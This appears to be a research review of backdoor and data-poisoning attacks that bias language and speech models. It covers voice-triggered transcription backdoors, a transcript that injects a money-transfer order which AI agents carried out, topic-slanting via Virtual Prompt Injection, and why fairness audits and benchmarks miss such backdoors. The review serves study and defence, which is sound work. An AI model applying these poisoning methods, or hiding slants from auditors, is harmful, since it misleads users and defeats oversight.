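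The attacker can fine-tune the speech model and has recordings of the target, but cannot access the model once it is in use. About two minutes of the target's real speech were enough, so anyone who has given a public talk or interview is at risk. In the main test, the target was a well-known actor, and the backdoored model replaced whatever the actor said with a fixed phrase. The team tested the models on recordings from sessions kept out of training.

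| Speech model | Target's recordings that set off the backdoor | Other people's recordings from the same collection that did | Recordings from a separate benchmark, FLEURS, that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% |

The two Qwen models, which are audio language models, were much less selective than Whisper and Parakeet, which only transcribe speech. On FLEURS, the Qwen models treated many strangers as the target. Even in Whisper-medium, the backdoor raised the word error rate for everyone else on FLEURS from 6.7% to 13.2%.

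The result for the main target was unusually strong. When Krčo and colleagues repeated the attack on Whisper-medium with four other actors, it succeeded only 49.9% to 67.7% of the time. Filtering the main target's recordings to imitate a telephone line cut the success rate from 90.2% to 53.2%, with large differences between training runs.

The backdoor can accidentally harm people who sound like its target. For one of the actors, 10.9% of recordings from the most similar voices set off the backdoor in Whisper-medium. In Whisper-large, all 22 false activations among people with the main target's accent came from two speakers. An average false-positive rate near zero can therefore hide a few people who set off the backdoor repeatedly.

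The team also trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing a "not". This worked in 35.0% of suitable recordings, compared with 3.4% for the unpoisoned model. In a third test, the speech model added an order to transfer money, and AI agents that received the transcript often carried it out.

Further training on clean speech almost eliminated the backdoor from Whisper-medium but did not reliably remove it from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. All five targets were individuals, and Krčo and colleagues did not test whether an accent or the typical voice of an age group could also serve as a trigger.

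### When the trigger is a trait of the user

With a language or a voice, setting off the backdoor is itself unequal treatment. A short calculation shows how this differs from other triggers. Let p be the share of a group's requests that contain the trigger, s the attack success rate and f the rate of false activations. The group then gets the target behaviour in this share of its requests:

p·s + (1 − p)·f

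If s and f are the same for groups A and B, the gap between them is

(p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>)(s − f)

If the trigger is a secret phrase, nobody types it by accident, so p is zero for both groups and there is no gap until someone inserts the phrase. If the trigger is a topic, suppose that 30% of one group's questions concern it and 5% of another's, with s at 90% and f at 2%. The gap is 0.25 × 0.88, or 22 percentage points. If the trigger is a trait that everyone in one group has and nobody in the other has, p is one for the first group and zero for the second, so the gap is s − f. That gap was 88.5 percentage points for the main target of the Whisper-medium backdoor.

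The people harmed cannot easily discover this, because each sees only their own answers. A German speaker who gets poor advice may conclude that the chatbot is bad at the subject, and friends who also use it in German will have had the same problem. If the user complains and the operator repeats the question in English, the answer will look fine. Rephrasing the question in German does not avoid the trigger either, and if the trigger is the user's voice, few people can change it.

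### Secrecy, precision and ease of discovery

| Trigger | Secrecy | Precision | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word or phrase | Hidden until someone inserts it, then conspicuous in the text | High, since accidents are unlikely | The phrase itself |
| Parts spread over a conversation | Each message can look normal | High with enough poison, otherwise one part may be enough | Long conversations that combine the right parts |
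| Topic | Questions look normal, but everyone who asks sees the effect | Selects a subject, and a group only loosely | Questions on that topic |
| Tone or form of answer | Requests look normal | Loose, since all kinds of people get angry or want short answers | The same questions in different tones and with different settings |
| Language | Invisible to people who use other languages | Usually high for the language, lower for a nationality or ethnic group | The same questions in many languages |
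| Voice | Absent from written transcripts | One person, and sometimes people who sound similar | Recordings of that person |

No trigger is best for an attacker in every respect. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* says an attacker should aim for specificity, which avoids accidental activations, and prevalence, which means the intended victims are likely to use the trigger of their own accord. A common trigger harms more people, but it also gives more people a chance to notice the backdoor.

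The difficulty of finding a trigger depends largely on the number of possibilities. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases. Testing 1,000 topics takes 1,000 conversations if each topic is tried alone, but 499,500 if every pair is tried. Testing 50 languages takes only 50 versions of each question. A language is therefore the easiest of these triggers to find, provided that the testers think of it and have people who can judge the answers.

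Triggers are much easier to find when you know what kind to look for. Dutta and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find their angry triggers, giving it three levels of background knowledge. It found more of them and raised fewer false alarms when they told it that the trigger was emotional, and did better still when they also told it the typical wording.

Voice triggers are harder to test for systematically, because a tester would need recordings of the person whose voice sets off the backdoor. That person could compare the system's transcripts with what they said. They would easily notice a fixed phrase in place of a whole sentence, but a missing "not" would look like an ordinary transcription error.

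## How biased output is measured, and when ordinary fairness tests miss it

Attack success rate and clean accuracy show whether a backdoor works, but not whether it treats people unequally. A backdoor that insults everyone who types a secret phrase can succeed every time without favouring any group. To find bias, testers have to compare the model's output across groups, and the result depends on what they count, which prompts they choose and how they score the answers.

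### Measures for chatbots

For abusive chatbots, a common measure is the toxic-response rate:

toxic-response rate = toxic replies ÷ all replies scored

Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter chatbot from 2023, on a set of conversations, 30% of which were offensive. When users wrote toxic messages, 50.8% of the chatbot's replies were toxic, compared with 8.8% after fine-tuning on clean conversations. With ordinary users the rate stayed near zero, so two testers could report very different rates for the same chatbot. The rate also doesn't show whom the replies insult. If a chatbot abuses only one small group, testers will notice only if they calculate a separate rate for prompts about each group.

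A slanted answer need not be toxic, so researchers also have another language model score its sentiment. Das and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to rate the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10. With scores s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> for n answers, the result is

negativity = (s<sub>1</sub> + … + s<sub>n</sub>) ÷ 10n

The unpoisoned model scored 0.13. An average of 0.5 could mean that every answer is fairly critical or that half are extremely critical, and a negativity scale is poor at measuring added praise. The score also doesn't reflect whether the criticism is true. It is most useful for comparing a suspect model with a clean one on the same questions.

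When the outcome is a yes or no, such as an answer or a refusal, the usual measure is the demographic parity difference:

|P(favourable outcome | group A) − P(favourable outcome | group B)|

In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) count an answer as favourable and a refusal as unfavourable, and they regard a difference of more than 20 percentage points as a high degree of bias. But a refusal is not always bad for the group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary chatbots refuse harmful requests more often when the requests are about historically marginalised groups. Testers have to decide which outcome is favourable for each type of request, because refusing to write an insult about a group protects it, while refusing to answer its members' medical questions harms them.

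### Measures for moderation classifiers

The demographic parity difference ignores whether a verdict is correct. If posts about one group contain more abuse, an accurate classifier will pass fewer of them, and the measure will show a gap. The equal opportunity difference avoids this by comparing only the posts that deserve to pass:

|P(passes | harmless post, group A) − P(passes | harmless post, group B)|

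This measure does not cover abusive posts, so it would miss a backdoor that lets through abuse aimed at one group. The accuracy gap, |accuracy for A − accuracy for B|, counts every error but does not distinguish between types. If a classifier is 90% accurate for both groups, the gap is zero, even if all its errors for group A are harmless posts that it removes and all its errors for group B are abuse that it leaves up.

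For backdoors, testers can calculate the attack success rate separately for each group:

success rate for A = triggered inputs about A that get the target label ÷ all triggered inputs about A

If the target label is "non-toxic", the attack success rate should be calculated only on toxic comments, since otherwise correct verdicts on harmless comments count as successes. In *BadFair*, Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) planted a backdoor in RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they trained to recognise toxic comments. The trigger was supposed to make it pass toxic comments only when they were on Jewish topics. The success rate was 91.1% for the target group and 21.8% for the other group. An earlier type of backdoor that did not distinguish between groups reached 98.1% and 97.9%. That attack was stronger by the usual measure, but with its trigger present, the model's accuracy differed between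 the groups by only 0.4 percentage points.

Xue and colleagues also ran an ordinary fairness audit on comments without the trigger. They included an older poisoning attack that has no trigger and mislabels training examples about the target group. All figures in the table are percentage points.

| RoBERTa classifier | Demographic parity difference, no trigger | Equal opportunity difference, no trigger | Accuracy gap, no trigger | Accuracy gap, trigger present |
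|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.3 | 7.4 | 2.7 | – |
| Mislabelled examples, no backdoor | 35.2 | 57.9 | 75.8 | – |
| Backdoored | 18.5 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 45.5 |

The audit easily detects the older attack. The backdoored classifier scores slightly worse than the clean one on all three measures, but an auditor without a clean version for comparison would have no reason to suspect it. The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure, since the clean classifier has a gap of 14.3 points on one and 2.7 on another.

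### Benchmarks that show a model still works

Researchers use general benchmarks to check whether a backdoor has damaged the model's other abilities. The most common is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Das and colleagues' clean model answered 46% of them correctly, and most of their backdoored models scored within five percentage points of that. Al Mamun and colleagues used MT-Bench, which scores how helpful answers are, and MD-Judge, a language model that checks whether a chatbot handles harmful requests safely. Their poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on both.

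Other scores compare a chatbot's replies with normal conversation. Cheruvu and colleagues report perplexity, Fréchet BERT distance, and GRADE. Fréchet BERT distance measures how far generated replies as a whole differ from human ones (lower is better), and GRADE rates how well a reply fits the conversation. Fine-tuning made half of Llama-2-Chat's replies to toxic users toxic. It also raised the model's perplexity from 4.3 to 5.3, but hardly changed its Fréchet BERT distance, which went from 0.102 to 0.098.

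These benchmarks can detect accidental damage but are nearly useless for detecting bias, because their questions rarely contain the trigger and their scores do not compare groups.

### An audit for a secret trigger

Suppose that a secret phrase appears in one of every 10,000 prompts a chatbot receives, and that an auditor draws 1,000 prompts at random. The probability that at least one of them contains the phrase is

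1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

The auditor would need about 30,000 prompts to raise this to 95%. Even then, the sample would probably contain only a few triggered answers, and someone would have to recognise them as more than ordinary mistakes. These figures also assume that the auditor samples real traffic. An auditor who wrote test prompts instead would have to guess the phrase.

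### An audit for a group trait

Now suppose that the trigger is a mention of the user's ethnicity, and that the chatbot refuses 23% of the prompts that name one particular group. Al Mamun and colleagues measured this rate in a medical chatbot. If refusals are independent of one another, the probability that 20 such prompts produce none is

(1 − 0.23)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

The auditor can expect four or five refusals and, if the responses are independent, will almost certainly see at least one. But if the 20 prompts are only reworded versions of four questions, and the chatbot treats all versions of a question alike, the chance of seeing no refusals is 0.77<sup>4</sup>, or 35%.

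A few refusals do not prove bias, because clean chatbots also refuse some harmless requests. If a chatbot refuses 2% of everyone's prompts, there is a 33% chance of at least one refusal in 20. Auditors need to compare refusals between groups, and the best way is a matched-prompt test. Al Mamun and colleagues asked 100 medical questions as a member of the target group, then repeated them with other ethnicities. They changed nothing else in the prompts, so a difference in subject or difficulty could not explain a gap in refusals.

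With n pairs of prompts, let b be the number of questions that the chatbot refuses only for group A, and c the number that it refuses only for group B. The gap is

(b − c) ÷ n

When a chatbot is asked the same questions for two groups, only the questions it refuses for one group and not the other show a difference in treatment. If the chatbot treats the groups alike, each of these one-sided refusals is equally likely to fall on either group. Five would all fall on the same group by chance 6.3% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time, so an auditor who uses the conventional 5% limit needs at least six. If the chatbot refuses 23% of questions for one group and none for the other, 20 pairs produce six or more refusals only about 30% of the time, and 40 pairs do so about 92% of the time. Twenty pairs are therefore usually enough to raise suspicion but not to establish a difference.

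A matched-prompt test can expose a backdoor whose trigger is a group trait, because changing the group adds or removes the trigger. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the test misses the backdoor because neither version of the prompt contains the phrase. This is true even if the backdoor harms only one group, as in Xue and colleagues' classifier. To find such a backdoor, testers would have to know the phrase and add it to both versions, or look for traces of the backdoor in the model's weights or internal activity.

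The test also works only if testers include the right group and signal it in the right way. A prompt can state the user's ethnicity outright or suggest it through dialect, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) treats these as separate signals. Some differences in the answers may be legitimate. Al Mamun and colleagues note that some illnesses and normal test values vary with ethnicity, so two patients may need different advice, though neither should get a refusal.

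A matched-prompt test measures a gap but does not identify its cause. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* found that, among religious groups, refusal rates were highest for Jews and Muslims in every ordinary model it tested. If a clean reference model is available, testers can subtract its gap from the suspect model's. The remaining gap still might not come from a backdoor, since the two models may have been trained on different ordinary data.

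### Averages, worst cases and small test sets

An overall average can hide a severe disparity that affects few people. Suppose that one group sends 2% of a chatbot's requests, and that the chatbot refuses 23% of these but only 2% of everyone else's. The overall refusal rate is

0.02 × 23% + 0.98 × 2% ≈ 2.4%

An operator who watches only the overall refusal rate sees it rise from 2% to 2.4%, although the chatbot refuses one group more than eleven times as often as the rest. Averaging the gaps across groups also hides the bias. If nine groups have no gap and a tenth has a gap of 21 percentage points, the average gap is 2.1 points.

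Reporting the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups can make a system look biased when it is not. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% for every group. With ten groups and 100 test cases per group, chance alone produced an average gap of 9.2 percentage points. With 400 cases per group, the average gap was still 4.6 points. The gap grows with the number of groups, because more groups mean more chances of an unusually good or bad result.

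Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the outcomes among the groups many times and comparing the real gap with the gaps that arise by chance. They estimate that about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting that one group has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%, and that a 5-point difference requires about 800 per group. Testers who also want results by language and type of error need that many cases for every combination of group, language and type of error.

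Many backdoor experiments use about 100 prompts per condition. That is enough to recognise a 90% success rate, but it leaves moderate effects uncertain. If a chatbot refuses 23 of 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate runs from about 16% to 32%. That interval includes the 20-point threshold that Al Mamun and colleagues use for a high degree of bias.

### Toxicity classifiers as measuring instruments

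Classifiers used to count toxic replies make more errors for some groups than for others. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used model, on African American English and Standard American English. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times higher for the African American English texts, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times higher. If a chatbot answers users in their own dialect, such a classifier could make it appear ruder to Black users even when it is equally polite to everyone.

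Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on hate speech without slurs or swear words and on harmless text that resembles hate speech, such as a post quoting an insult to condemn it. Only four of the 55 combinations of system and language came close to the accuracy of individual native speakers. In English, an ordinary toxicity classifier flagged 51.8% of the harmless texts and missed 42.1% of the hateful ones. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model from 2025, flagged 26.2% of the harmless texts and missed 8.6% of the hateful ones.

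That guard model was much less reliable in some other languages. It missed 63.4% of the hateful texts in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin script. It also flagged fewer harmless texts in Hindi than in any other language, so an audit that counted only wrongly flagged posts would have ranked Hindi speakers as best treated. Developers designed the guard models to screen chatbot requests rather than social media posts, which may explain some of the errors.

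Classifiers also recognise some kinds of harm better than others. In Cheruvu and colleagues' tests, Perspective API caught 84.0% of replies that agreed with a toxic statement but only 50.5% of those that expressed a biased opinion about a person or group. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 69.5% of the first kind and 83.7% of the second. Researchers who used Perspective to look for a backdoor that produces stereotypes would miss about half of the stereotyped replies. The team measured its own toxic-response rates with a classifier tuned to avoid false alarms. As a result, the classifier found only about 60% of offensive replies in its test set, so those rates are probably too low.

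Perspective will close at the end of 2026. Researchers will then be unable to score new models with it, so future results will be hard to compare with existing ones. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorted 223 research papers by how they used the tool and found that 61 relied on it to evaluate language models.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge whether an answer is slanted or evasive, which a toxicity classifier cannot do. But its errors distort the measured rates in a predictable way, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Let θ be the true share of biased replies, q<sub>1</sub> the share of biased replies that the judge flags, and q<sub>0</sub> the share of unbiased replies that it passes. The judge will then on average report

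(q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1)·θ + (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)

A judge with q<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> = 0.7 correctly labels 90% of biased replies and 70% of unbiased ones. If 23% of a chatbot's replies to one group and 2% of its replies to another are biased, the judge will flag 43.8% and 31.2% as biased. Both rates are far too high, but the gap between them is 12.6 points instead of the true 21. A judge that makes the same errors for both groups therefore understates the disparity.

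A judge that makes errors at different rates for different groups can produce a false gap between them. If it wrongly flags 10% of replies in standard English and 20% of replies in a dialect, the measured gap will be 10 points even when the chatbot is unbiased.

Testers can correct for known errors by solving the formula for θ:

θ = (reported rate + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) ÷ (q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1)

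Estimating q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> requires a sample of replies that people have also labelled. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a judge of the quality above, it takes about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide, even with unlimited test prompts. A fairness audit needs a separate labelled sample for each group, because the judge's error rates may differ between groups.

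The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is poor, because the denominator approaches zero as the judge's verdicts approach random guessing. Small errors in the estimates of q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> then produce large errors in θ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the estimated difference between two models can even have the wrong sign, so a tester could wrongly conclude that a backdoored model is less biased than the clean one.

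How well models judge chatbot answers depends on what they are asked to judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same chatbot answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. For English answers to requests about violence and other overt harms, alpha was 0.90 on whether the chatbot had refused and 0.60 on whether the answer was safe. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, and for automated decisions about people, alpha on safety was −0.04.

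The six judges gave the same verdict on the safety of that advice 74% of the time. This higher agreement is weak evidence that they judged well, because most of them called nearly everything safe and would usually have agreed even without any insight. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice at all. An audit using it as the judge would have reached a very different result from one using any of the other five. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which judges were right.

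Using the same judge for a suspect model and a clean one cancels out some of these leanings, since a judge that is too strict will be too strict with both. This works only if the judge makes the same errors on both models' answers, which is doubtful when the models write in different styles.

### Human ratings

Researchers usually test a model judge against people's judgments, but many studies collect few of them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people check 90 items, each a chatbot answer paired with a specific rule it might have broken. Chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.71 between the model judge and the people, and 0.76 among the people themselves. This is good evidence that a model judge can do well when the question is precise, but 90 items split among several groups would be too few to show whether the judge is equally accurate for every group.

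Agreement among raters also varies a lot between tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 answers almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.967, so any large disagreement with the two model judges was probably due to errors by the models. Hate speech is more contentious. In Sabadin and colleagues' French test set, native-speaking annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless texts as hateful. The guard models matched or beat the annotators in French only because the annotators did so poorly.

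Researchers often combine several people's ratings into a single label, which conceals such disagreements. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that this often makes model judges appear to match or surpass humans. It tested descriptions of computer code, but the same could happen with toxicity, where raters' attitudes affect their verdicts. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to overlook toxicity in anti-Black language but to see it in African American English. If a few such people label the sample that testers use to correct a model judge, the corrected results will reflect their prejudice.

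## Chatbots that give slanted or false answers on a chosen topic

An attacker can slant a chatbot's answers on one subject without adding false statements, because many questions have more than one acceptable answer. For example, a summary of a politician's career can be accurate whether it focuses on successes or failures.

### "Spinning" a language model

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, presented the first attack built on this observation. Their models summarised, translated or continued text, and slanted the result whenever the input contained a trigger word, such as the name of a person or company. They trained each model to do its normal task well and, when the trigger appeared, to produce text that a second model would score as, for example, positive. The attack does not work on classifiers, because a text has only one correct label, so changing the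 label makes the output wrong.

The main experiment used a version of BART with 140 million parameters to summarise BBC news articles. The unmodified model's summaries were positive 41.2% of the time. With positive spin, the share was 65.3% when the trigger appeared and 40.3% when it did not. Negative spin raised the share of negative summaries from 58.8% to 73.6%. Positive spin lowered the usual quality score, which measures overlap with summaries written by people, by only 1.5 points, from 41.7 to 40.2. On a collection of articles from 38 news publishers, positive spin raised the share of positive summaries by only 2.5 percentage points.

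The same sentiment classifier guided the training and scored the results, so a model could score well by learning the classifier's quirks. Output from GPT-2, a small text generator, went from 48.3% to 94.4% positive. But one of its sample passages praises "fantastic" food and jobs in the middle of a report about unemployment and broken promises, which a reader would probably find odd.

### Virtual Prompt Injection

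Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, applied the idea to chatbots that follow instructions. The attacker chooses a topic and an instruction, for example to describe a certain politician negatively. The poisoned training examples pair ordinary questions about the politician with answers that obey this instruction, but the instruction itself appears nowhere in the data. The model learns to answer as though it were there, which is why Yan and colleagues call it a virtual prompt. Let T be the set of all questions on the topic and p the virtual prompt. The backdoored model M then behaves as follows:

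- M(x) = the answer to x with p added, if x is in T
- M(x) = the answer to x alone, if x is not in T

The virtual prompt can be any instruction, including a harmless one. Yan and colleagues used the same method to make a model reason step by step on school mathematics problems, and its accuracy rose from 5.5% to 15.5%.

For the bias experiments, the researchers poisoned the training data of Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot fine-tuned from Meta's first Llama model on 52,000 examples. They replaced 1% of the examples with poisoned ones, then asked the model 200 new questions on each topic. ChatGPT classified each answer as positive, neutral or negative towards the topic. The researchers trained separate models for negative and positive bias.

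| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, after negative poisoning | Positive answers, clean model | Positive answers, after positive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 35.5% | 73.0% |

Openly asking the clean model to be negative had less effect than poisoning, producing negative answers 11.0% of the time for Biden, 21.0% for OpenAI and 25.5% for abortion. Alpaca did not follow instructions very well, whereas the poisoned examples showed it what kind of answer to give.

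A small number of poisoned examples was enough to bias the model. With 26 poisoned examples, or 0.05% of the training set, 26% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 52 examples 40% were. Poisoning more than 1% of the training set did not raise the share further. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the test questions, some of which asked for plain facts or for Biden's achievements and left no natural room for criticism. Adding balanced examples on the same topic weakened the effect. In one test, adding enough to make up 1% of the training set cut the share of negative answers about Biden from 44.5% to 13.0%.

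The slant was mostly confined to the targeted topic. After the poisoning against Biden, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36.0% for Donald Trump. The largest side effect on a related topic came from the poisoning against OpenAI, which raised the share of negative answers about DeepMind from 6.2% to 11.5%.

On general questions, GPT-4 rated the quality of the model poisoned against Biden at 5.0 out of 10 and the clean model at 5.1. On questions about Biden, the poisoned model scored 5.3 and the clean model 7.3, so an evaluator would have found the difference only by asking about him. Yan and colleagues read the answers and thought people would struggle to recognise the bias without consulting other sources.

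Alpaca is now obsolete, but the effect also appeared in larger models of the time. When the team trained adapters for Llama models of increasing size, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0% at 7 billion parameters to 40.5% at 65 billion. The team also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, after which 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

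A slant trained on one subject can spread to others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning answers to economics questions. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation. The model then shifted in the same political direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, while its score on school mathematics problems changed by no more than one percentage point. Alpaca's slant may have stayed narrow partly because 99% of its training examples were ordinary, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the shift in GPT-4.1 persisted when the slanted answers were mixed with generic data. An attacker who wants a narrow effect may therefore get a broad one, which testers would have more chances to notice.

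### When the model's builder is the attacker

Yan and colleagues assumed an outsider who could slip a few examples into the training data, while Das and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled the whole training process. Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations, most of them on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. They kept Yan's three topics and poisoned 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the fine-tuning data.

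They compared two methods with token triggers and three with topic triggers. The token methods were Huang and colleagues' composite attack, which is triggered only when several words appear together, and EmbedX, which works through the model's internal representation of words. The topic methods were Virtual Prompt Injection, plain fine-tuning on slanted answers, and direct preference optimisation with slanted answers as the preferred ones. The table gives mean negativity over all topics and poisoning rates, on a scale from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13. Paired figures are for two ways of composing the poisoned answers.

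| Method | Trigger | Attempts at negative bias | Attempts at positive bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite attack | Words | 0.21 and 0.17 | 0.11 and 0.12 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 and 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.37 and 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.13 and 0.14 |
| Preference optimisation | Topic | 0.29 and 0.26 | 0.15 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better than token triggers at planting negative bias. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because it comes mainly from one method, Virtual Prompt Injection. Plain fine-tuning also used a topic trigger, and it did no better than the two token methods. Virtual Prompt Injection was also the only method whose poisoned answers came from GPT-4, while the others used answers from Llama-2 itself. Das and colleagues think this is why it did so well. If they are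 right, the results reflect the quality of the training answers more than the kind of trigger.

The effect of the poisoning rate also depended on the method. Virtual Prompt Injection was no stronger at 100% than at 5%, which agrees with Yan's finding that the effect levels off early. The composite attack's effect rose from about 0.12 to 0.28. The effect of plain fine-tuning stayed between 0.11 and 0.17 until all the training data was poisoned, then rose to about 0.25 for abortion, 0.45 for Biden and 0.57 for OpenAI.

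When 100% of the training examples are poisoned, there are no ordinary examples to teach the model when to behave normally. Das and colleagues measured negativity on the chosen topics and accuracy on general knowledge, but not negativity on other topics. Their tests therefore could not distinguish a model with a backdoor limited to the chosen topics from one that had become negative about everything.

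In most cases, the backdoor barely reduced general knowledge as measured by MMLU, and models poisoned by Virtual Prompt Injection scored exactly as well as the clean one. The exceptions came from preference optimisation. It produced the highest negativity score of any model before backdoor removal, 0.61 for Biden, but that model's MMLU accuracy had fallen from 46% to 21%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so any buyer who ran a standard benchmark would have rejected the model.

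The team repeated two of the methods on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 and got similar results. Plain fine-tuning again had a strong effect only at a poisoning rate of 100%, where negativity reached 0.57 for OpenAI. The study did not use human raters or test a newer family of models. Das and colleagues also tried two ways of removing the backdoors. These weakened most of the backdoors but either damaged the model or required running a second model beside it.

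### Why planted praise seemed to fail

Attempts to bias the models positively had almost no success. Negativity never fell below 0.10 for any topic, method or poisoning rate, and preference optimisation made the models slightly more negative on average. Das and colleagues offer two explanations.

The first explanation, taken from Yan and colleagues, is that the clean model was already positive, so there was little room to make it more positive. The failure of preference optimisation fits this explanation well. The preferred answers were positive, but the rejected ones came from the model itself and were usually positive too, so the pairs contained little difference to learn from.

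A lack of room can explain a small gain, but it does not make praise harder to teach. Yan's figures allow a rough test. If a share of answers rises from a to b, the gain as a proportion of what was possible is

(b − a) ÷ (100% − a)

For positive poisoning this comes to 60% for Biden, 83% for OpenAI and 58% for abortion, and for negative poisoning it is 45%, 70% and 24%. Positive poisoning therefore had the larger effect on all three topics after accounting for the different starting points. The comparison somewhat favors positive poisoning, since many answers only had to move from neutral to positive, while most of those that became negative about Biden must have started out positive. But it gives no sign that positive bias is harder to plant. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's summaries show a similar pattern, with 41% of the possible gain for positive spin and 36% for negative.

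The second explanation is that positive text was harder to learn because it was less probable under the model. Das and colleagues measured the perplexity of their training answers under the clean Llama-2. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability the model gives to a typical token.

| Topic | Perplexity of positive answers | Perplexity of negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 6.07 | 5.59 |
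| Joe Biden | 7.24 | 5.39 |
| OpenAI | 7.53 | 6.03 |

For Biden, the model gave a typical token a probability of about 14% in the positive answers and 19% in the negative ones. Das and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities of the positive and negative answers to each question. On average, the negative answers had higher log-probabilities on every topic, by 9.77 for abortion, 18.89 for Biden and 21.52 for OpenAI. This second measure adds little because it uses the same probabilities and also depends on answer length.

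The two explanations are hard to reconcile. A model that tends to give positive answers should assign positive text a higher probability, yet Das and colleagues infer from the perplexities that Llama-2 associates these topics more strongly with negative text. Both observations can be true if perplexity reflected style as well as attitude. Llama-2's own answers may have been mildly approving and carefully balanced, and strong praise may differ more from that style than measured criticism does. In that case, the perplexities show that these particular positive answers were unusual, but are weak evidence of the model's leanings. The study did not compare positive and negative answers written in the same style.

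A chatbot can be trained to produce an output without much difficulty even if it was initially unlikely to do so. Wang and colleagues' models learned to insult people who asked school questions in German, which a clean chatbot would hardly ever do.

The way Das and colleagues measured bias is a simpler explanation. Their judge, GPT-5-nano, scored each answer from "no negativity" upwards, and its instructions put positive and supportive answers at the bottom of the scale. A neutral answer and a highly positive one could therefore both score 0. Starting from 0.13, the average could rise by 0.87 but fall by only 0.13, and adding praise to an answer that was already free of criticism could hardly change its score. We can't tell from the experiment whether the positive backdoors failed or the scale didn't capture their effect.

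Yan's measure at least separated neutral answers from positive ones. On abortion, the share of positive answers rose from 35.5% with the clean model to 73.0% with the backdoored one. This is the best evidence so far that a backdoor can make a chatbot praise a chosen topic, though it comes from one topic and one small model. A fairer test would score neutral answers at the middle of the scale and use topics on which the clean model doesn't already lean either way.

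### Is a topic really a trigger?

When the trigger is a rare phrase, a tester who knows it can ask the same question with and without the phrase. This is impossible when the trigger is a topic, because removing Biden from a question about him changes the question. Ordinary mistakes about a subject also appear only when that subject comes up, so topic-targeted poisoning without a separate trigger is a borderline case of a backdoor.

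Yan and colleagues concede in a footnote that their attack is strictly speaking "targeted poisoning" and that they use the word backdoor loosely. Usage varies between researchers. *ToxScreen* (2026), for instance, applies the word to test models that turn negative about one named person, although no particular word triggers the change. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) traces the inconsistency to vocabulary that researchers developed for classifiers and does not fully suit models that write text.

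A planted slant most resembles a backdoor when the model treats the slanted topic differently from very similar ones, as Alpaca did with Biden and Harris. Planted falsehoods fit the definition less well, though they can harm users just as much. A model that has learned a false claim about a vaccine may repeat it as it would any other fact, without having learned a rule about when to give false answers.

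### Medical misinformation

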